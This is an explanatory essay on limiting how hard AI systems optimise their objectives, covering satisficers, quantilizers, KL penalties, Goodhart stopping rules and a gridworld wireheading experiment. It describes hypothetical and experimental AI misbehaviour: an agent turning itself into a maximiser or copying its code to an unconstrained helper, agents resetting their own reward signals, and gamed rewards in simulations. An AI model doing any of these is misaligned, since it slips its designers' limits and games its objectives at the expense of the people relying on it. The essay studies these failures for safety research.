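### Why a satisficer might become a maximiser

Armstrong argues that a satisficer has an easy way to reach its threshold, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. His argument rests on an inequality:

E(U, if an agent that maximises U exists) ≥ E(U, if an agent that satisfices U exists)

The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes settles for less, so the maximiser does at least as well unless other agents punish maximisers. If the satisficer's task is complicated and rewriting its own code is simple, creating a maximiser is the easier way to get the task done. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers have found a very good way to ban them from creating maximisers.

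One of his readers gave an example in which a satisficer would have to become a maximiser to meet its threshold. Sally wants an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where she can take 9 or refuse them and receive 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected total is 8.5, which is below her threshold. If she became a maximiser she would refuse the 9 and receive 10, which would raise her expected total to 9. She has to make this change before the coin toss.

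Another reader replied that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, because she could decide to refuse the 9 and then do so. Armstrong thought this further supported his view, since such a satisficer would already behave like a maximiser in many situations.

The argument shows that creating a maximiser is an acceptable plan for a satisficer, but not that a satisficer will choose it. To make 100 paperclips, bending some wire is probably simpler than writing a new AI. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficer might prefer modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, challenges the common assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so. But a satisficer wouldn't have to change itself. Another reader pointed out that it could build a maximising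 helper to gather resources, and that the helper might carry on after the satisficer had what it needed.

The danger depends on what the new agent would maximise. Armstrong's satisficer gains utility from every extra paperclip but accepts 100 as enough. A maximiser with the same utility would keep making paperclips. If the utility stopped rising at 100, a maximiser would have no reason to make more, except as spares, but it could still check the paperclips endlessly.

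A reader made a similar point using a utility function that equals 1 when the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. An agent with this utility would prefer to stay as it is, because a machine that made as many paperclips as possible would push the expected number outside that range. Armstrong answered that such an agent is just a maximiser with bounded utility, and that the disagreement was about words. The distinction does matter for design, though, because a new agent that shares the old one's utility will inherit a limit written into that utility, but not the old agent's willingness to settle for less than the maximum.

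Adding goals doesn't by itself avoid Armstrong's argument. He showed that an agent with two thresholds, N₁ and N₂, can combine them into one:

U₃ = min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)

It then looks for a plan in which U₃ is above zero on average. The reader who had raised the point replied that each added goal still makes it harder to satisfy the whole list while neglecting something people care about that isn't on it. This is plausible when the omitted thing usually occurs alongside things on the list, but neither of them tested it.

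### Delegating to a stronger optimiser

A reader of Pihlakas's post objected that a moderate agent might still create an extreme one. The reader imagined an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and is "lazy", meaning that it is slightly averse to every thought and action. It wouldn't build a fortress around the bin to make the paperclips slightly safer. But it could rent a server, copy its own code and remove the laziness from the copy. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of success to 99.99%, and after that to 99.9999%. The reader argued that having other objectives wouldn't prevent this, because the original could pursue those while the copy built the fortress.

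Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that homeostasis was meant to be only one of several properties a safe agent needs. He also disputed the assumption that delegation has no downside for the agent. He argued that the main agent should remain responsible for its helper, and that a properly built helper would share the main agent's other objectives and turn to those instead of building walls forever. He thought a customer who orders 100 paperclips would probably take them away, so they would not need guarding indefinitely.

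Whether this answers the objection depends on what the penalties cover. Laziness penalises only the agent's own effort, not the copy's. A target for total electricity use would include the copy's consumption, and an agent that foresaw the overrun would have a reason not to start the copy. But if the fortress takes up farmland and no objective covers farmland, the penalties don't protect the farmland. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the things the designer left out are most at risk.

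A different reader thought Pihlakas's design was a great way to build agents with roughly human intelligence and speed that can't make large numbers of copies of themselves. This claim is more modest than Pihlakas's and easier to defend, because such agents would be less able to build a fortress or a more powerful successor.

### A capped reward that agents still failed to use well

Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments concern agents that are good at pursuing their objectives. A trained system might instead fail to learn what its objective rewards. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found this failure in an experiment with a reward for satisfying needs. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid within 640 steps. It earned up to one point for reaching the goal, with a higher score for getting there sooner.

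The agent also had three needs, which were to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew slightly at every step until the agent relieved it. The agent's *drive*, D, was the sum of the squares of the three needs, so it started at 0.75. At each step, the agent earned the fall in its drive, or lost points if the drive rose. Over a whole attempt of T steps, the values in between cancel out:

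(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎

Since the drive can't be negative, no behaviour can earn more than 0.75 from the needs. If a need grows back, the agent loses as much as it will later earn by relieving it again.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero but did nothing for the task, so the agent could wirehead by satisfying the reward directly. The first use of this action could earn 0.75, but later uses only recovered what the agent had lost as its needs grew. An agent that never reached the goal could therefore earn at most 0.75, however often it used the action. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every one by using the action once or twice and also reaching the goal, so solving the task was still the best policy.

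The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and most of those that could reset their needs never learned to solve the task:

| Task | Runs solved without the reset | Runs solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Find the key, unlock the door, reach the goal | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Find the key, unlock the door, pick up a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of its attempts near the end of training. The first task had 80 runs, 20 in each of four training settings.

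The agents that failed acted almost at random rather than pressing the reset obsessively, and in two of the four settings they pressed it less often than chance. They still collected 93 to 96% of the maximum reward available from their needs. Metoyer suggests that random behaviour already earned nearly all of this reward, and that the frequent relief drowned out the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

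The needs were useful when the agent couldn't tamper with them. In one setting, 11 of 20 runs solved the first task with the task reward alone, and all 20 did when Metoyer added the needs. Once the agent could also reset the needs, only one run succeeded. Metoyer then charged the agent for each press in that setting:

| Price per press | Runs solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
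| 1 | 20 of 20 |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough for every run to solve the task, although the agents learned more slowly than those that had no reset. Metoyer had expected this penalty to be too low and predicted that only three of the 20 runs would succeed. The results didn't support nine of the 23 hypotheses recorded before the tests, including this one.

The experiment has one author and covers two small gridworlds and a single learning algorithm. Metoyer calculated the value of the best routes only after the experiments. The needs also couldn't fall below zero, so the agents never faced a penalty for excess. The results are therefore evidence about a capped reward rather than about everything Pihlakas proposes. BioBlue did include such a penalty, and its language models still overshot their targets in some runs. In both experiments, the objective favoured stopping at a sensible point, but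 the systems didn't behave accordingly.

### Which failures a finite target removes

A cap or a homeostatic target removes the reason to produce ever more of something. It also removes the appeal of reckless gambles, since a huge success is worth no more than an ordinary one. A satisficing threshold offers less protection, because the agent may accept a gamble or build a successor that maximises.

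A finite target can reduce distortion if it is within the range where the metric tracks the real goal. An agent that seeks an ordinary score has no reason to favour options whose scores contain large errors. But somebody has to know where that range ends, and they can't learn this from the metric alone.

If the metric is wrong, people or machines can reach the target without achieving the goal. English hospitals met a finite target by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. A finite target also doesn't protect anything the designer forgot to include, or ensure that training produces a system that pursues it properly. It doesn't limit how hard an agent works to make certain of success, unless the objective penalises that effort. A quantilizer addresses this last problem differently, by limiting how hard the agent searches for a better plan.

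## Can the amount of optimisation be limited instead?

A developer who can't correct a metric can still limit how hard a system pursues it. The developer can stop training early, penalise the system for departing from behaviour that people already trust, or have it pick at random from a set of good options. These methods leave the objective unchanged, but they still require a rough idea of how wrong the metric could be.

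### Stopping before the goal declines

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why training on a proxy can first raise the true reward and then lower it. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then moves it along that face.

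The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Suppose a walker wants to get as far north as possible, but her compass needle points 40° east of north. At first, every 100 metres she walks with the compass takes her 77 metres north. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20° south of east. If she follows it, every 100 metres takes her 34 metres further in the needle's direction, so she seems to be making progress, but it also takes her 34 metres south.

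Suppose she knows only that north is within 40° of the needle, on one side or the other. If her path is at an angle φ to the needle, north could be as much as φ + 40° away from her path, and she may be losing ground once that total exceeds 90°. At that point her progress in the needle's direction drops below sin 40°, or 64 metres per 100 walked. Karwowski and colleagues prove the general rule. If the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ, training should stop when:

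proxy gained per unit of distance < sin θ × (proxy gained per unit when nothing is in the way)

With a bound of 10°, training can continue until the proxy's rate of improvement falls to 17% of its unobstructed rate, but with a bound of 60° it has to stop when the rate falls to 87%. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so as training goes on, the rate keeps falling and the goal becomes more likely to decline.

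The rule guards against the worst case, so it can stop the walker too early. She stops at the fence, but if north had been 40° to the other side of the needle, following the fence would have taken her 87 metres north for every 100 metres walked.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Each proxy mixed the true reward with a randomly chosen one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The rule prevented every decline, but following it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

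The researchers knew the true reward, so they could measure the angle. A developer would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking experts to judge a sample of behaviour. Training stops too soon if the estimate is too high, and the rule may give no protection if the estimate is too low.

Even in these small worlds, the exact calculation was too large, so the researchers approximated it. More recent rules for language models include Khalaf and colleagues' stopping rule and Gui and colleagues' cap on the number of answers. Researchers using these rules look for the decline instead of predicting it, but they need examples whose true quality is known.

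### Penalising departures from a trusted model

When developers train a language model on human feedback, they commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The model then maximises:

average score − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how differently the two models behave. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the answers the new model writes. If a model starts to give one kind of answer half the time instead of 1% of the time, and changes nothing else, the divergence is about 1.6. β sets the size of the penalty for each unit of divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

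Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's average score is near zero, and its chance of writing an answer that scores above t is 1 in t³. A new model could write such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behave as before. This would raise the average score by about 10 or more, whatever t is. The table compares the divergence between the two models in this case with the divergence for a light-tailed score, where the original chance is 1 in eᵗ.

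| Score exceeded (t) | How often the new model exceeds it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the new model behaves like the old one 99.999% of the time, so it is hardly more useful. But with a heavy tail, its score still rises by at least 10 with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the term means only that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it causes a disaster. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty does improve results on the goal.

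The theorem shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the divergence would more likely grow together. They are more worried about the common practice of holding the divergence near a fixed level. If a model already earns a huge score from rare cheating, training could then raise the score most by making each cheat more extreme. The model's ordinary answers could slip back towards their original quality to keep the divergence within the limit.

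Capping the score of each answer removes the heavy tail, but it can distort the goal. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards could receive the same score for a large loss as for a ruinous one, and so would have no incentive to avoid the worse outcome. Capping only the average score doesn't help, because a model can reach that cap with a few extreme answers and leave the rest unchanged.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the original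 language model was so unlikely to write this text that using it 1% of the time would raise the divergence by 13 and the average score by only about 0.02.

These tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them, and the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The results also don't explain why Gao and colleagues saw the goal decline in similar systems. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any, and those errors are normally distributed. The highest scores then go to middling answers, so optimisation ends up achieving nothing. A KL penalty may not prevent this, so they conclude that it can't be the only reason training on human feedback has worked.

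### Choosing at random from the best ordinary options

A quantilizer limits optimisation more directly. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The designer supplies a *base distribution*, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks those actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction q and picks one of them at random, weighted by their original probabilities.

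The guarantee follows from the way the probabilities change. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards most actions, so it has to scale up the probabilities of the rest to make them add to 1. Since the kept actions had a total probability of q, it divides each by q. Discarded actions get zero, so for every action:

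Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now give each action a cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

If ordinary behaviour has a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a risk of at most one in 100,000, and one with q = 0.01 has a risk of at most one in 10,000. These limits hold even if nobody knows which actions are dangerous or why.

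The guarantee also helps a designer choose q. Suppose ordinary plans have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their hidden costs average 0.005.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Highest possible hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

Keeping the best tenth gives the highest guarantee. Beyond that, the score can hardly rise, while the possible cost keeps growing.

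A quantilizer limits each action separately, unlike a KL penalty, which limits an average. In the last row of the heavy-tail table, the new model made extreme answers 10 trillion times likelier. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make them at most ten times likelier. One reader, commenting on *Explained simply quantilizers*, considers this guarantee the important part of Taylor's work, since developers were already penalising departures from a base model. The reader recommends quantilizing when people can specify a safe policy but know almost nothing about how much harm departing from it could do.

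Choosing the best of N answers gives a similar guarantee. An answer can win only if it is drawn, and its chance of appearing in N draws is at most N times its chance of appearing in one. Capping N therefore limits expected harm, including hidden harm. With best-of-10, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single draw.

MIRI gives the example of an AI system that has to reduce cancer rates. It could do so by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness, but hardly anyone would consider that, so a quantilizer would be unlikely to choose it. The same reasoning applies to Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If only one ordinary plan in a million involves building one, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000 choices.

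In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the rewards in all three. One agent was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so it leaned and fell over. Another trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely.

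Quantilizers, which learned from the best-scoring human attempts, did better than these agents on every task. Compared with plain imitation of all the human attempts, the quantilizer that kept the top 1% did much better at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse at pinball and at driving a car out of a valley. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, but it assumes that the agent can reproduce the best attempts exactly, and keeping the top tenth of 380 recorded games leaves only 38 to learn from.

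### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee covers one choice at a time, and a long task involves many. Suppose a disaster requires six particular steps in a row, and people take each of them one time in ten, so they take all six once in a million attempts. If each step also ranks in the top tenth, a quantilizer that chooses step by step with q = 0.1 makes each one ten times as likely, so it takes all six and the disaster is certain.

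The agent could instead rank whole six-step plans and choose from the best tenth, which brings the limit back to one in 100,000, but it would then get only as much optimisation from six steps as it previously got from one. The same problem returns if a disaster depends on several plans together. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

A bad baseline also weakens the guarantee. If one ordinary action in a thousand is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has no guarantee, because every action it chooses from could be disastrous. Nobody can write down a complete list of safe actions with their probabilities, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate people, and that model would add errors. Rare dangers are also hard to measure, because observing a thousand ordinary actions gives little information about a one-in-a-million risk.

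The baseline may also change once people know how it will be used. A reader of *When to use quantilization* raised the case of teachers paid according to test scores. The author replied that a quantilizer here would be a school that hires at random from the teachers above some score. This works if the pool contains only a limited amount of "counterfeit performance". If every teacher games the test as hard as possible, nothing limits how misleading the scores are.

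The formula also assumes that the hidden part of an action's value is a loss. But a quantilizer that discards 90% of ordinary actions also loses any unmeasured good those actions did. In a call centre, it might discard every plan that leaves time for fixing faults. Carey proves that if hidden benefits and losses could both be unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If benefits could be unlimited but losses could not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimisation, never from a quantilizer in between. *When to use quantilization* argues that fully general, autonomous AI could have enormous hidden effects in both directions, which would leave imitation as the only safe choice. It leaves the question open for some narrower tasks.

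Quantilizers may struggle to compete with maximisers. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks from the best 1% of what people already do, whereas a maximiser can use a strategy nobody has thought of. Quantilizing also takes computing power, since drawing from the top 1% means generating about a hundred options for each one used. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives this as a reason to doubt that quantilizers are competitive, and argues that they become more dangerous the more powerful they are relative to the underlying model.

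However, power and danger need not rise at the same rate. In the table of guarantees, moving from pure imitation to the best tenth nearly doubles the score and adds at most 0.045 to the hidden cost. Rivals are a harder problem, because the guarantee covers only the quantilizer's own actions and does not prevent a maximiser from taking its customers or resources. A company under pressure would also be tempted to lower q, and each cut weakens the guarantee in proportion.

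### A limit for all general-purpose AI?

Maier and colleagues want a "principled limit" on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI. They suggest that developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or could restrict the complexity of what a model can represent so that further training would achieve nothing. They don't give a threshold or say who should set one.

They start by rejecting the assumption that a trained model satisfies its training objective. A model can represent only some functions, it learns from limited data, and training ends before it finds the best settings. They are right that all three errors occur in practice. But a model that misses its objective also doesn't maximise it perfectly, so theorems about extreme optimisation apply to it less directly. Stopping training early would deliberately increase the third error.

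Their next claim, that harm is the default, doesn't follow from the tail theorems. Their claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance is better supported, but it makes the proposed remedy difficult to carry out. Someone who can't estimate the breaking point can't tell whether stopping at a given moment leaves a safety margin. Karwowski and colleagues had to assume a limit on the error to prove that their rule was safe.

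A developer could instead base the limit on what people have tested. If an audit has checked a reward model's choices among 32 answers, the developer would allow no more than 32 until somebody ran a larger audit. The developer would not need to estimate the breaking point, but the limit would be provisional and would cover only one system and one kind of task. Maier and colleagues point out that a widely used system changes the world it learns from, so an old audit may no longer be a good guide.

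The evidence for restricting the model's capacity is mixed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, limiting the size of the language model would hardly have moved the peak, and limiting the size of the reward model would have made the decline worse. But a weaker model would have found it harder to break into another company's systems.

A developer that limited optimisation on its own would lose performance relative to its rivals. A lasting limit would therefore probably need a regulator or an agreement among developers, with a way to check compliance. Outsiders can check a model's size or the computing power used to train it more easily than how far its metric has diverged from its goal. But a limit on size or computing power would restrict a developer with a good metric as much as one with a poor metric.

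Maier and colleagues think the sacrifice is worth making because losing control of AI would be irreversible. How strict a limit should be depends on how likely that loss is and on the benefits people would give up, and the paper estimates neither.
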